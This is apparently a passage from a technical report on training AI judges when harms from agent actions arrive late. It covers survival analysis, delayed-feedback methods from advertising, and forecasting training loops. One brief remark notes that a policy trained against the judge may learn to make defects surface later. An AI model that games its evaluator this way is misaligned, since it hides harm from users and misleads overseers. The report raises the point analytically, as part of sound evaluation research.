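The Fine-Gray model is a regression for the cumulative incidence. It keeps deleted changes among the records at risk, so the defect rate after day 60 is 12/100 instead of 12/60. According to Rahman and colleagues, Xia and Miller used this model in the comparison of maintenance mentioned earlier.

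The drawback is that anything that makes deletion more likely lowers the estimated defect rate, even if it has no effect on quality. A judge could learn that throwaway scripts are safe because teams soon delete them. That would correctly forecast harm, but it would be useless as advice on how to write code. *The importance of censoring in competing risks analysis of the subdistribution hazard* warns that users of the model often overlook how censoring affects its results. For example, if a team deletes a change on day 40 and the cutoff falls on day 100, the change should still count as at risk after deletion, but only up to day 100.

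### Rare harms and slow harms

Most code changes never produce a defect report. Cure models take their name from patients whose disease never returns, and they include this possibility explicitly. They estimate both π(x), the probability that the event ever occurs, and F(t | x), the delay distribution among records where it does. A record without an event at age a contributes

log[1 − π(x) · F(a | x)].

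Chapelle's model of the delay between a click on an advertisement and the resulting purchase, described in the next section, has this form.

π and F are hard to separate because the harm rate observed by a given day is their product. At day 60, action A and the third action from the earlier examples have the same observed harm rate, although A's harms are three times as common and much slower to appear. A cure model would fit 60-day-old records almost equally well with common, slow harms or rarer, faster ones, and the result would depend mainly on the shape that developers had assumed for F.

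Longer follow-up distinguishes the third action from A. Between day 180 and day 365, about 76 of 1,000 cases of A would produce their first harm, compared with about 9 of 1,000 cases of the third action, because nearly all of the third action's harms occur by day 180. When the survival curve flattens while many records are still under observation, developers have evidence that the remaining actions are mostly safe. They can't tell how far the curve will fall if it is still falling when the data end.

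A flat stretch in the curve doesn't prove that the remaining cases will never cause harm. The curve may look flat because few old records remain, or because the harm occurs only on certain dates. For example, a bug in a year-end tax report could have no effect for eleven months. *No cure for cure models* argues that "never" is an unnecessarily strong claim when follow-up is finite, and recommends describing such cases as having a low event rate instead.

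Training a judge usually doesn't require estimating whether harm will ever occur. If the target horizon is 365 days and enough records have reached that age, developers can use the hazard model to estimate the probability of harm by day 365 without assuming, as a cure model does, that some cases will never lead to harm. A cure model is useful mainly for predicting beyond the age of the oldest records, where developers have the least evidence to support it.

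### Where the assumptions fail

All of these corrections use the records that developers can still observe to fill in the ones they can't. This works only if, among records with the same inputs, those whose observation stopped early would have had later events at the same rate as the rest. A data freeze normally meets this condition, but it isn't met when badly served users leave, as described earlier. Some of these users leave before reporting a fault they noticed, and others stop using the code before the fault shows.

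Developers can make the condition more plausible by using better information about who leaves. IPCW has an advantage here because its weights can use data that the judge never receives, such as complaints or falling usage in the weeks after the action. If unhappy users are more likely to leave, the unhappy users who stay get larger weights. This works only if the recorded signs capture the reasons for leaving.

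The methods also need some records of every kind to run to the target horizon. If developers can follow only one record in 50 that far, that record gets a weight of 50, and one unusual case can dominate the estimate. If they can follow none, as with a newly released agent, weighting can't make up for the missing outcomes. A hazard judge will still output numbers for the later intervals, but it will base them on older agents or other actions it treats as similar. The output doesn't show that the judge is extrapolating, so developers should check how many comparable records support each interval.

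The delay distribution must also stay the same between the records and the actions that the judge will score. A new error-monitoring tool can reveal defects sooner, while a policy trained against the judge may learn to make them surface later, as in the silent fallback example. In both cases, combining early hazards from recent records with late hazards from older ones gives a wrong total.

Developers can watch for changes in delay with the same-age comparisons described earlier, though they can't check late hazards until enough time has passed for the harms to appear. They can also count how many records reach the horizon. The assumption of independent censoring is harder to check, because it concerns events that nobody observed.

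### Why the records can't test for independence

Tsiatis (1975), in *A nonidentifiability aspect of the problem of competing risks*, proved that more data doesn't remove this difficulty. He considered animals exposed to several causes of death. Researchers see only when each animal died and from which cause, but they want to know how long the animals would have lived if only one cause had existed. Censoring has the same structure, with the harm as one "cause" and the user's departure as the other.

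By the theorem, a set of independent causes could produce any pattern of observed times and causes. A model that assumes independence can therefore match the observations perfectly even when the assumption is false. Tsiatis noted that researchers often took such a match as support for their estimates, and showed that it provides none.

His numerical example has two causes that depend on each other. With one setting, the true probability of surviving the first cause alone to age 8 (in arbitrary units) is 45 percent. The standard calculation, which assumes independence, gives 24 percent, and even an infinite sample would not reveal the error.

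The proof makes no assumption about the shape of the survival curves or the effect of inputs, so its result may not hold once such assumptions are added. *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (1989) gives conditions under which inputs make the answer recoverable in two common families of models, one of which assumes proportional hazards. This helps a judge's developers only if they have good reason to believe those conditions hold, and proportional hazards can easily fail, as actions A and B show.

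### Bounds, sensitivity analysis and follow-up

Developers can still work out how wrong their estimate could be. Suppose that in the 100-record example, the 44 younger records without a harm ended on day 60 because their users cancelled. The true rate is 18 percent if none of those users would have had a harm by day 180, and 62 percent if all of them would have. Bedford and Meilijson, in *The marginal distributions of lifetime variables which right censor each other*, credit Peterson with the general form of these bounds.

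The bounds need no assumption about why users left, but they are often too wide to be useful. Developers could establish that one action is safer than another only if the two ranges didn't overlap. Labelling every unresolved record "no event" gives the lower bound, so when the event is a harm, developers who do this are assuming the best case for every user who left.

Sensitivity analysis narrows the range by limiting how much the users who left are assumed to differ from those who stayed. Of the 44 users who stayed past day 60, 6 had a late harm. The table shows the results for different assumed rates of late harm among those who left.

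| Late harms among users who left, compared with those who stayed | True harm rate by day 180 |
|---|---|
| None | 18% |
| Half the rate | 21% |
| The same rate (assumed by Kaplan-Meier and IPCW) | 24% |
| Twice the rate | 30% |
| Three times the rate | 36% |
| Every departed user | 62% |

If a rival action has a well-measured harm rate of 35 percent, the ranking holds unless departed users had almost three times the usual rate of late harms. If the rival's rate is 26 percent, a much smaller difference would reverse the ranking. Calculating this threshold seems to me the most useful routine check, because it turns an untestable assumption into a number that people who know the users can debate.

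Most recent statistical work does something similar with more elaborate models. A copula is a formula that links the time of the event to the time of censoring, often with one parameter for how strongly they depend on each other. *Overcoming Dependent Censoring in the Evaluation of Survival Models* (2025) calls assuming a copula a partial solution. Developers could try several values of this parameter, as the table does for the rate.

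Other researchers try to estimate the dependence. *Bootstrap-Aggregated Method-of-Moments Estimation of the Copula Correlation Parameter for Marginal Survival Inference* (2026) argues that this is possible because Tsiatis's result applies only when the survival curves can have any shape. *Dependent Censoring Based on Geometric Optimization* (2026) also uses a parametric model to make the answer recoverable. But *Max-Stable Survival Copulas under Dependent Censoring* (2026) repeats the warning that without further restrictions, the data may not contain enough information. *Bounds for the regression parameters in dependently censored survival models* (2025) points out that the methods in a recent review all restrict the dependence to get a single estimate. None of this work removes the need for an assumption from outside the data. I think a judge's developers could defend a range of plausible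 rates more easily than a particular copula.

The best remedy is to collect some of the missing outcomes. Once the horizon has passed, developers could pick 20 of the 44 departed users at random and find out what happened to them. If 6 of the 20 had a late harm, the estimate for all 44 is about 13, and the overall harm rate is about 31 percent, give or take 7 points because only some departed users were sampled. Developers have to reach nearly everyone they pick, because if only the angriest users reply, the survey has the same problem as the original data.

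Before the horizon passes, developers can sometimes pay for early labels, for instance by having experts intensively test a random sample of recent changes. Gaikwad analyses the ideal case, in which paying reveals the true label at once. If the ordinary process delivers labels for a share q of n examples, then B randomly chosen early labels raise the effective sample size from roughly nq to nq + B. In his simulations, choosing examples where candidate models disagreed and labels were likely to arrive late worked better than choosing at random. However, the guarantee for random samples doesn't cover examples chosen this way, and developers would have to reweight them to estimate harm rates. Expert testing is also less reliable than the ideal case, since a tester who never tries a second currency will approve the invoice change.

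## Delayed-feedback models from online advertising

Advertising companies have been correcting for late outcomes since at least 2014, because their income depends on it. Many advertisers pay only when a click leads to a conversion, such as a purchase, so the company choosing the ad has to estimate the probability of a conversion while the page loads. The conversion can happen as much as a month after the click. Campaigns and shoppers' habits change in the meantime, so companies retrain their models daily or even hourly, on clicks whose outcomes are still unknown. Several of their methods are useful for AI judges, but the methods' good results depend on conditions that judges rarely meet.

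Much of this research uses the Criteo data set. It holds 15.6 million clicks from 60 days, with the time of each click, the time of any conversion, and 17 features that Criteo mostly leaves unexplained for confidentiality. A conversion counts if it comes within 30 days of the click, and 22.7 percent of the clicks led to one. About 30 percent of the conversions came within an hour.

### Chapelle's model

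Most later work starts from Olivier Chapelle's *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (2014). Chapelle used one model for whether a click ever converts and another for how long the conversion takes. For a click with features x,

p(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·x)) and λ(x) = e^(v·x),

where p is the probability of a conversion, λ is the rate at which conversions arrive among clicks that will convert, and w and v are the weights that training adjusts. The delay is exponential with mean 1/λ. A click that converted after a delay d contributes the likelihood

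p(x) · λ(x) · e^(−λ(x)d),

and a click with no conversion by age a contributes

1 − p(x) + p(x) · e^(−λ(x)a).

The last expression adds the probability that the user will never buy to the probability that the user will buy but hasn't yet. This is the cure model from the previous section with an exponentially distributed delay.

Suppose p is 20 percent and the mean delay is five days. An ordinary "no" label adds −log(0.80), or 0.223, to the loss. Under Chapelle's model, a click with no purchase after one hour adds only 0.002, so it has almost no effect on training. After 30 days it adds 0.2225, nearly the same as an ordinary "no". An unresolved click therefore gradually comes to count as a failure, at a speed that depends on how long similar purchases usually take.

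The two parts must be fitted together, because estimating how many purchases are still to come requires knowing the delay, and estimating the delay requires knowing which clicks will convert. One method alternates between two steps. It first uses the current p and λ to calculate the probability that each unresolved click will still convert. In the example, a five-day-old click has an 8.4 percent chance. The method then refits p, counting that click as 8.4 percent of a purchase and 91.6 percent of a non-purchase, and refits λ from the observed delays and the unresolved clicks, weighting each unresolved click by its probability of converting. It repeats both steps until the estimates settle. After training, the company uses only p.

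Yasui and colleagues repeated Chapelle's experiment on the Criteo data, training on three weeks of clicks and testing on the next day, for seven periods. A logistic regression that ignored the delay had an average log loss of 0.4076, and Chapelle's model reduced it to 0.3989. Fitting took about 140 hours in total for the seven periods.

The exponential curve is the weakest part of the model because it falls steadily, while real purchases rise and fall with the time of day. *Delayed Feedback Modeling for the Entire Space Conversion Rate Prediction* (2020) found that Chapelle's model beat methods that ignored delay but gave somewhat unstable results on public data, and attributed the instability to the mismatch between the curve and the real delays. Later researchers replaced the exponential with a flexible curve built from many small pieces.

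In *Display advertising*, Safari, Altman and Loughin (2017) keep the delay model but avoid the slow joint fit. They first train the ordinary model, which treats every unresolved click as a "no". They then look for values of p, the probability that a click eventually converts, that reproduce the ordinary model's estimates when multiplied by the share of conversions expected by each click's age. They also list assumptions of Chapelle's model: the probability of a conversion stays the same over time, a conversion can't be undone, and almost no conversions arrive after a fixed window.

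### What later methods do with a fake negative

Later methods differ in how they treat a record labeled "no event" whose event will arrive later. Action A from the earlier examples causes harm 30 percent of the time, but only 18.1 percent of that harm has appeared by day 60, so a judge that ignores delay estimates a harm rate of 5.4 percent.

**Importance weighting.** Yasui and colleagues keep the observed labels and change how much each record counts. Unlike IPCW, their method keeps the unresolved records. The weights are

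1 / F(a | x) for a record with an event, and

(1 − p(x)) / (1 − p(x)F(a | x)) for a record without one.

For A at day 60, each harm counts 5.5 times and each unresolved record counts 0.74 times, which brings the estimate back to 30 percent. But the weight for unresolved records depends on p, which developers are trying to learn. Yasui and colleagues estimate the weights by treating the data as if collection had stopped a week earlier. They check which of the conversions now on record would have been missing then, and train a separate model to predict this from a record's features and age.

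The pretend freeze works only if most late events have been recorded by the real freeze. Suppose a judge's developers set the pretend freeze 60 days before the real one. Actions that were 60 days old at the pretend freeze are 120 days old at the real one, when their recorded harm rates are 9.9 percent for A and 15.0 percent for B. The method would treat those rates as final, so the corrected judge would still rank A as safer. To get the ranking right, the developers would have to set the pretend freeze about 148 days before the real one, because A's recorded harms don't overtake B's until day 208.

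On the Criteo data, importance weighting lowered the log loss further, to 0.3928, in about 2 hours of training. It did not rank clicks significantly better than Chapelle's model did. In a 14-day live test against a model that ignored delay, it brought 31 percent more conversions at 28 percent higher cost. The cost per conversion was 2 percent lower, which was not statistically significant. The gain seems to have come much more from correcting estimates that were too low, which led the company to bid more and win more auctions, than from picking better clicks. A judge used only to rank attempts would gain little from such a correction.

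**Re-inserting late events.** *Follow the Prophet* (2021) points out that Chapelle's model and importance weighting are hard to use when a system trains continuously on a stream of new data. Ktena and colleagues, in *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction* (2019), used a simpler procedure. Every record enters training at once with the label "no event". If the event arrives later, the system adds a second copy labelled "event". When all events have arrived, 100 cases of A have produced 100 "no" copies and 30 "yes" copies, so a model trained on them learns b = 30/130, or 23.1 percent. The correct probability is

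p = b / (1 − b),

which is 30 percent. This needs no delay distribution at all, but it assumes that late events arrive at the same pace as new actions with late events enter the stream. That holds when usage is steady. If usage doubles every 90 days, there are always too few old actions to supply the late harms, and the corrected estimates settle at 9.1 percent for A and 13.0 percent for B. These are the same wrong figures that a growing log gave without any correction.

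Adding second copies only of the clicks that convert also changes the mix of inputs, because those clicks then appear twice. In *Real Negatives Matter*, Gu, Sheng and colleagues (2021) therefore also re-insert the clicks that ended without a conversion and adjust the weights to match. To do the same, a judge's developers would have to set a date on which a change with no defect report is permanently counted as clean.

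**Waiting briefly, then re-inserting.** Elapsed-time sampling is a compromise between waiting and training at once. The system holds each record for a short window w, labels it, and adds a "yes" copy if the event arrives after the window. If L is the share of events that arrive after the window, the weights are

1 + pL for a record with an event, and

(1 − p)(1 + pL) / (1 − p + pL) for a record without one,

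as given by Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Cascaded Delay Feedback for Online Net Conversion Rate Prediction*. With a 60-day window, A's weights are 1.25 and 0.92, much closer to 1 than under importance weighting, because the late harms themselves eventually enter the data. The method needs a good estimate of L, which usually comes from a delay model trained on older logs, and it uses the current model's own estimate of p. *Capturing Conversion Rate Fluctuation during Sales Promotions* (2023) blames inaccurate weights for the disappointing results of earlier re-insertion methods.

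**Label correction.** The last approach replaces the label itself. In its simplest form, an unresolved record gets the label

P(event still to come) = p(x)(1 − F(a | x)) / (1 − p(x)F(a | x)),

a number between 0 and 1. For A at day 60 it is 0.26, so training treats each unresolved record as 26 percent harmful and 74 percent safe. Chapelle's alternating fit does this too, but newer methods train a separate model to recognise fake negatives. *Unbiased Delayed Feedback Label Correction for Conversion Rate Prediction* (2023) tested how well such a model works. Its AUC for telling fake negatives from real ones ranged from 0.87 down to 0.78, and it did worse the longer the delay.

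The same study found that long-delay conversions were harder to predict even for a model trained on complete labels, so correcting the labels can't remove that difficulty. If late harms from AI actions are also less obvious than early ones, a judge trained on complete labels would still miss more of the late harms.

### TWICE

Li and colleagues built TWICE, the model mentioned earlier, for the advertising system of the video company Kuaishou. It starts from the product derived earlier, applied to a short window o:

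P(conversion within o) = P(conversion within v) × F(o),

where v is the target window of 30 days and F(o) is the share of those conversions that have arrived by o. In the main experiments, o is one hour.

Kuaishou trains each factor on a different stream of data. Every click enters the first stream once, an hour after it happened, labelled by whether it has converted by then. This stream trains the 30-day probability, with the delay estimate held fixed. Conversions enter the second stream as they arrive and train only the delay estimate. When Li and colleagues let the second stream change the main model as well, its AUC fell from 0.8413 to 0.8395 on the Criteo data.

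Arrival times alone give a misleading estimate of delay, because they also depend on how many clicks there were on each past day. Suppose an AI agent made 100 changes last month and 300 this month. Twenty percent of changes cause a defect report, and half of those reports come in the month of the change and half in the next. This month there are then 30 reports about new changes and 10 about old ones. If the judge's developers relied on these counts, they would conclude that 75 percent of reports come in the month of the change, when the true share is 50 percent. They would then expect too few late reports and underestimate the harm.

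TWICE corrects for this by comparing arrivals with the number of conversions expected from each past period. For equal time intervals, the probability that a conversion arriving today has a delay in interval k is

Q(k) = Rₖqₖ / Σ Rⱼqⱼ,

where qₖ is the probability of a delay in that interval and Rₖ is the sum of the conversion probabilities that the model predicted for clicks from the matching period. Training adjusts the q's to make the observed delays likely. In the example, R is 60 for this month and 20 for last month. Half of each arrived this month, which gives the correct answer. R uses predicted conversions instead of plain click counts because some periods bring better clicks than others.

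The delay estimate uses only ten broad features, such as the type of conversion, the industry and the device. If it used every feature, almost every click would be in its own group and could not be compared with others. On Kuaishou's own data, the AUC was 0.9135 with the same delay curve for all clicks, 0.9185 with ten features and 0.9187 with twenty.

Li and colleagues compared TWICE with the earlier methods by replaying the Criteo log hour by hour. They scored each method's predictions for the next hour's clicks against those clicks' eventual 30-day outcomes.

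| Method | AUC | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the delay | 0.8353 | 0.3996 |
| Chapelle's model | 0.8366 | 0.3970 |
| Importance weighting | 0.8378 | 0.3950 |
| Elapsed-time sampling | 0.8385 | 0.3939 |
| Label correction | 0.8392 | 0.3928 |
| TWICE | 0.8413 | 0.3901 |
| Complete labels (impossible in practice) | 0.8426 | 0.3890 |

AUC varies by less than one point across the whole table. Even with no correction, the model ranked clicks nearly as well as it would have with perfect labels, so differences in delay between clicks seem to have harmed the ranking little. Delay does much more harm with actions A and B, whose order reverses, than with these purchases. The table therefore doesn't show how any of the methods would perform on data where the worst outcomes are also the slowest to arrive.

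Kuaishou also tested TWICE for eight days on 10 percent of its live traffic and waited for the 30-day window to close before calculating the results. Compared with a system that already used a form of importance weighting, TWICE raised revenue by 1.858 percent and conversions by 2.061 percent. The ratio of predicted to observed conversions improved from 0.961 to 0.990. The company then switched all its traffic to TWICE. This is strong evidence that the method works for advertising, although the company ran the test itself.

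Li and colleagues assume that, within each group of similar clicks, the logged predictions are right on average for every period and conversions follow a delay distribution that doesn't change over the window. They acknowledge that the live system meets these conditions only approximately, and don't claim the delay estimates are always unbiased.

An error that affects every period equally cancels out of Q(k). But if the judge becomes stricter or more lenient with each update, the old predictions still in the log are no longer comparable with the new ones.

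### Successes that come undone

Safari and colleagues' list rules out conversions that are later reversed, but customers return things. Luo and colleagues studied this with data from the shopping app Taobao. They call a purchase that the customer keeps a net conversion, with probability

P(net conversion) = P(purchase) × (1 − P(refund | purchase)).

The estimate is too low when purchases are missing and too high when refunds are missing. In the analysis, purchases counted only if they happened within 3 days of the click, and the observation window for purchases and refunds together was 6 days.

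Luo and colleagues compared a model that predicts the two parts separately with one that predicts net conversions directly. The AUCs were almost the same, at 0.7525 and 0.7514, but the direct model overpredicted net conversions by 24 percent and the two-part model by 4 percent. They explain that the direct model groups refunds with clicks that led to no purchase, although the two have different causes, and tends to rely on signs that the user intends to buy.

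An AI agent's successes can be reversed in the same way. Maintainers merge a change and later revert it, or a support agent closes a case and the customer reopens it. Suppose maintainers merge 80 percent of an agent's changes and later revert 15 percent of those, so 68 percent last. If all the merges but only a fifth of the reversals have happened by the training cutoff, 77.6 percent of changes look like lasting successes. If only half of the merges have happened, and a fifth of the reversals among those, the figure is 38.8 percent. The estimate can therefore be too high or too low, but it is more likely to be too high because software merges often take days and defects often take months to surface.

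Modelling the two steps separately is probably the most useful idea here for a judge. The merge step has many recent labels, so developers can keep it up to date. The reversal step can rely on older records and a delay correction. With a single label for "lasting success", developers would have to treat recent merges as either final or unknown. The two-step model also lets developers see whether a policy improved because maintainers accepted more of its work or because more of the work lasted.

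Luo and colleagues found that users who bought often also bought quickly, and users with high refund rates tended to ask for refunds sooner. Their system uses this link between delay and outcome when ranking clicks. The delays aren't yet known when a judge scores a new action, but the judge's developers could use them to improve the labels of partly observed records.

### Benefits that build up

Some outcomes are amounts that grow over time. In *Delayed Feedback Modeling for Post-Click Gross Merchandise Volume Prediction*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied the total value of purchases within 7 days of a click, again on Taobao. Of the 7.16 million clicks in their data that led to a purchase, 54 percent led to more than one. Purchases made right after the click accounted for only about 40 percent of the final value, and the share was above 60 percent after one day.

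The system first estimates whether a click will lead to one purchase or several, then uses a separate predictor for each case because the totals are distributed very differently. It also scales up the partial total to estimate the final one. After the 7 days, it removes some of the influence of the earlier, incomplete label. Its accuracy was 2.19 percent higher than that of the best alternatives.

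In a preliminary experiment, a model updated continuously on partial totals had a higher AUC (0.8165) than a model updated daily on complete totals at least 7 days old (0.8055). Purchase values on Taobao change considerably from hour to hour, so recent data were more useful than correct labels. AI tasks probably don't change that fast, and a judge's label can be more seriously misleading than a partial purchase total.

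Gao and Yang's *Multi-Head Online Learning for Delayed Feedback Modeling* (2022) had already predicted value per click by splitting it into periods. One part of their model predicts what arrives on day 1, another what arrives on day 2, and others cover longer delays such as days 8 to 30. The total is the sum

E[value] = Σ E[value arriving in period k].

Each part can train on the newest records that cover its full period. This suits recurring benefits of an AI action, such as minutes saved each day, because the early parts can learn from the current agent's records while the later parts still depend on records from older versions.

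Unlike purchase totals, which can only grow, the value of an AI action can also fall. Suppose the faster invoice export saves the team 5 minutes a day. After 30 days it has saved 2.5 hours, and scaling that up to a year predicts a benefit of about 30 hours. On day 140 the customer reports the currency bug, and correcting the invoices takes 60 hours. By then the export has saved less than 12 hours, so the team has lost about 48 hours overall. Multiplying the early savings could not have predicted this loss. Developers need to estimate late losses separately, from records old enough to include them, and subtract them from the benefits.

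### Which parts carry over to AI judges

Advertising has far more data than studies of agent-written code. At the conversion rates reported for TWICE, the Criteo log contains about 3.5 million conversions and Kuaishou's data set about 1.1 million. Thousands of clicks can belong to the same campaign and differ in only a few details. The main study of agent-written code had fewer than 3,000 pull requests, each for a different change. If 5 percent of 3,000 changes led to a defect report, developers would have 150 events to estimate both the probability of a report and its delay from.

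Dividing those events into ten groups would leave about 15 in each. If 18 percent of a group's defects arrive within 60 days, the estimate of that share would have a standard error of about 10 percentage points. An estimate of 8 percent instead of 18 would more than double the corrected harm rate. Using only a few broad features for timing, as TWICE does, is therefore even more important for a judge. A developer might estimate one delay curve for interface changes and another for changes to financial calculations, while the judge reads the full task to estimate the probability of harm. The drawback is that unusual tasks get the delay curve of ordinary ones.

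The 30-day window is just as important. The Criteo data doesn't count purchases after day 30, so every click has a final label after a month, and the company can regularly compare its delay estimates with complete records. Harm from an AI action has no such end date. If a judge's target horizon were 365 days, a live test like Kuaishou's would take 373 days to give a final result.

The exponential curve also fits long delays poorly. With a median of 90 days, the curve would put fewer than one defect in a trillion beyond 11 years, yet Cabral and colleagues found a delay that long. Differences between projects can explain part of this mismatch, since a mixture of fast and slow exponential delays has a longer tail than any one of them. Even so, a flexible curve up to a stated horizon would be safer than Chapelle's formula.

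Advertising models commonly assume that delays are stable, and *Capturing Conversion Rate Fluctuation during Sales Promotions* treats promotions as a case where conditions change too quickly for the usual methods. An advertising company has complete records from the new conditions within weeks, but when a new agent or monitoring tool changes the delays for an AI judge, its developers might need a year to get complete records.

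Finally, most of the corrections above assume that a recorded event is real and that only the "no event" labels can be wrong. This is reasonable for purchases, which the payment system records. Defect reports are less reliable because they can be mistaken, attribute the defect to the wrong change, or concern something the user never asked for. The earlier studies of repairs reached conflicting results even on whether agents' code did better or worse than people's.

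Importance weighting makes such mistakes larger. Suppose a kind of change never causes harm, but 1 percent of such changes get a false defect report within 60 days. If developers apply A's delay correction, each false report counts 5.5 times and the estimated harm rate becomes 5.5 percent. Checking early reports by hand would be worth the effort for actions with large weights, since a few wrong labels can largely determine the estimate. Capping the weights would limit the effect of a false report but leave part of the delay bias uncorrected.

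For a coding agent, the most useful parts of these methods are separate estimates of probability and delay, TWICE's correction for the number of past actions, and the two-step treatment of successes that are later reversed. Developers could apply them with monthly updates, since hourly retraining would add almost no new information about defects that take months to appear. Re-insertion on its own is a poor choice for a fast-growing product. Label correction is easier to adopt because it only requires replacing a yes/no label with a probability, but for a new agent, developers would estimate that probability mostly from older agents' defects.

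## Training loops that wait for outcomes, and how long to wait

Advertising companies correct incomplete labels because they can't wait a month for complete ones. A developer with a slower product can wait for each record's outcome before training on it. Researchers have built such training loops for AI systems that forecast public events. The outcomes took a day to a few weeks to arrive, and the forecasts improved. Longer waits mean training on older records. Training on past events can also go wrong because the answers may already be in the model's training data, or the events that have resolved may not be a fair sample.

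### Store, hold, backfill, train

For the invoice change, the loop would run as follows.

1. On day 0, the system stores the user's request, the agent's change, the date and everything the agent could see, including the code and the discussion thread as they stood that day. It also stores the agent's version and how probable the change was under that version.
2. The system keeps the record in a queue without a label.
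3. When the customer reports the currency bug on day 140, the system finds the record and fills in the outcome and its date, which engineers call backfilling. If no report had come by day 365, it would have filled in "no defect".
4. The judge trains on the completed record and sees only what the system stored in step 1.

Skipping the first step and reconstructing later what the agent could have known can let in information from after the question opened. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, searched Google and DuckDuckGo for about 390 resolved forecasting questions, limiting results to pages from before each question opened. For 71 percent of the questions on Google and 81 percent on DuckDuckGo, at least one page contained major information from after that date. At least one page revealed the answer for 41 percent of the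 questions on Google and 55 percent on DuckDuckGo. One page about North Korean missiles was dated 2017, but its publisher had kept updating it through 2023.

On 93 questions with such giveaways, a model that read the most revealing pages had a Brier score of 0.108, compared with 0.242 when it read only clean pages. A judge's developers would have the same problem with a discussion thread, which by now may link to the bug report. Saving a copy of the thread on day 0 is easy and avoids this.

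### FutureWorld

*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) runs the whole training loop in real time. At 20:00 each day, the system gives a model 500 questions whose answers should be public the next day, such as whether Dallas's highest temperature will fall in a certain range. The model has to search the web at least once before it states a probability, and the system saves its searches, the results and the answer. At 20:30 the next day, the system looks up the outcomes and computes the reward, which is the negative Brier score. It then updates the model on the completed records.

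Han and colleagues trained three open models with three to eight billion parameters for eight days. They then gave the starting version and all eight daily versions of each model the same 500 new questions on the same day, so differences in difficulty could not explain the results. Accuracy generally rose with each day of training, and the Brier score and calibration error fell, though the paper plots these gains without giving exact figures. Because the comparison is only with the starting versions, it shows that the loop improves the models but not how much better real outcomes are than some other reward.

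Even with a one-day wait, the system could not retrieve an answer at the scheduled time for an average of 35.65 percent of questions over five days, and it discarded those questions. Han and colleagues count this as a limitation, because some of the answers would have appeared a day or two later. Discarding the questions could also bias the training data. Suppose half of the events happen, and the system finds the answer on time for 80 percent of those but only 49 percent of the others. About 36 percent of questions would then be missing, and events would appear to happen 62 percent of the time in the remaining data. Returning unresolved questions to the queue would avoid most of this loss and bias.

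### Records from an older model

FutureWorld's model answers each batch half an hour before it learns from the previous day's outcomes. Every record therefore comes from a version one update older than the version it trains. With daily updates and a 140-day delay, the gap would be about 140 updates.

This matters when developers train a policy directly on the outcomes, because the standard method assumes that the current policy produced the actions. To correct for actions that an older policy produced, developers can weight each record by the action's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the old one. The system stores the old probability in step 1 for this purpose.

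Suppose the old agent tested a second currency in 2 percent of tasks and the current one does so in 60 percent. Each old record with such a test then gets a weight of 30, and 1,000 old records provide about as much information as 55 from the current agent. The weights can become extreme for long outputs. If every one of 1,000 tokens is 1 percent more likely under the new policy, the whole output gets a weight of about 21,000. Common training methods limit the weights, which keeps training stable but reduces how much older records can correct the policy.

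This affects a judge less, because it learns how an action turned out, which doesn't depend on which version of the agent chose it. It still needs examples of what the current agent does. In the example, only 20 of the 1,000 old records include the behaviour that is now the most common. Han and colleagues did not measure how much the one-day gap worsened their results. The effect was probably small, but their experiment doesn't show how large it would be with a gap of several months.

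### Learning from events that have already resolved

A developer can avoid waiting for outcomes by training on past events and hiding everything published after the prediction date. Turtel and colleagues did this in *Future-as-Label*, the forecasting study described at the start. A second model, which they did not train, looked up what had happened. The forecaster's reward was the log score, which is the judge's log loss with the sign reversed. Under this score, misplaced confidence lowers the reward heavily. If an event doesn't happen, the reward is −0.92 for a forecast of 60 percent and −2.30 for a forecast of 90 percent.

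On the Metaculus questions, the model's Brier score fell from 0.247 to 0.179 after training. The untrained score was hardly better than the 0.25 that comes from always answering 50 percent. Taking the median of seven of the untrained model's answers gave 0.239, and a model seven times larger scored 0.211. Calibration error also fell by about half after training, from 0.2175 to 0.1042.

This is good evidence that outcomes can teach a model to state better probabilities, but it is little evidence about late or censored outcomes, because Turtel and colleagues used only events that were guaranteed to resolve and discarded unclear cases. Developers of a judge have no such guarantee, and the records they would have to discard are the late and censored ones that this report is about. All four researchers work at Lightning Rod Labs, and the paper links to the company's data-generation platform, so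 they have a commercial interest in the result. They have published the training data and the model, so others can check the result.

One outcome can also be used to score several predictions. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a model forecast each event on several dates before it resolved, and scored every forecast against the same result. This turned 1,028 events into 3,965 training tasks, though the tasks still contain only 1,028 independent outcomes. The Brier score, in the version for questions with several possible answers, fell from 0.731 to 0.626. Giving every answer equal probability scored 0.771. Training on several dates worked better than training on one.

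Ye and colleagues also found a problem in GRPO, the training method that all three forecasting projects used. GRPO compares several answers to the same question and usually divides the differences in reward by their standard deviation, which distorts the probabilities the model learns to give. If the true chance of harm is 10 percent and the model's answers cluster around that figure, the rewards vary about nine times as much when harm occurs as when it doesn't. After the division, a harm counts only about a ninth as much as it should, and training pushes the answers towards roughly 1.2 percent. Removing the division fixes this. Any judge trained with GRPO to predict rare harms would be worth checking for the same problem.

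### The case for not waiting

In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained a forecasting model without using outcomes, by having another model rate its research and reasoning. They argue that outcomes are slow to arrive, and also noisy because a careless forecaster can be lucky. In 150 attempts at 30 questions that they checked by hand, attempts with reasoning errors reached the right answer about as often as those without.

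On 126 questions from the betting site Polymarket, the model's Brier score improved from 0.221 before training to 0.162 after it learned from examples of good research sessions, and then to 0.147 after training on the ratings. On another benchmark, training on the ratings improved the score from 0.192 to 0.151. A second version, trained on the same ratings with a different algorithm, improved much less.

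The manual check is weaker support than it looks because its 30 questions gave only 30 independent outcomes, too few to detect a moderate difference. If errors in reasoning really have no connection with wrong answers, they may not matter much, and rewarding their absence would then achieve little. The benchmark gains suggest that rewarding it did help, but Chai and colleagues needed outcomes to establish that. For the invoice change, a list of good practices would help only if its author had thought of second currencies. Lucky and unlucky outcomes also average out over many records, unlike fake negatives.

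### When the model already knows the answer

Language models are trained on much of the public internet, which may include the outcomes of past events. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) describes a model asked to read a 2021 statement by the US central bank's rate-setting committee. If its training text includes commentary from 2022, the model can recall that inflation rose instead of inferring it from the statement. A judge trained on open-source code could do the same, because its base model may have been trained on the bug report that followed a change. Recall would give the judge a low loss but would not help it judge new changes.

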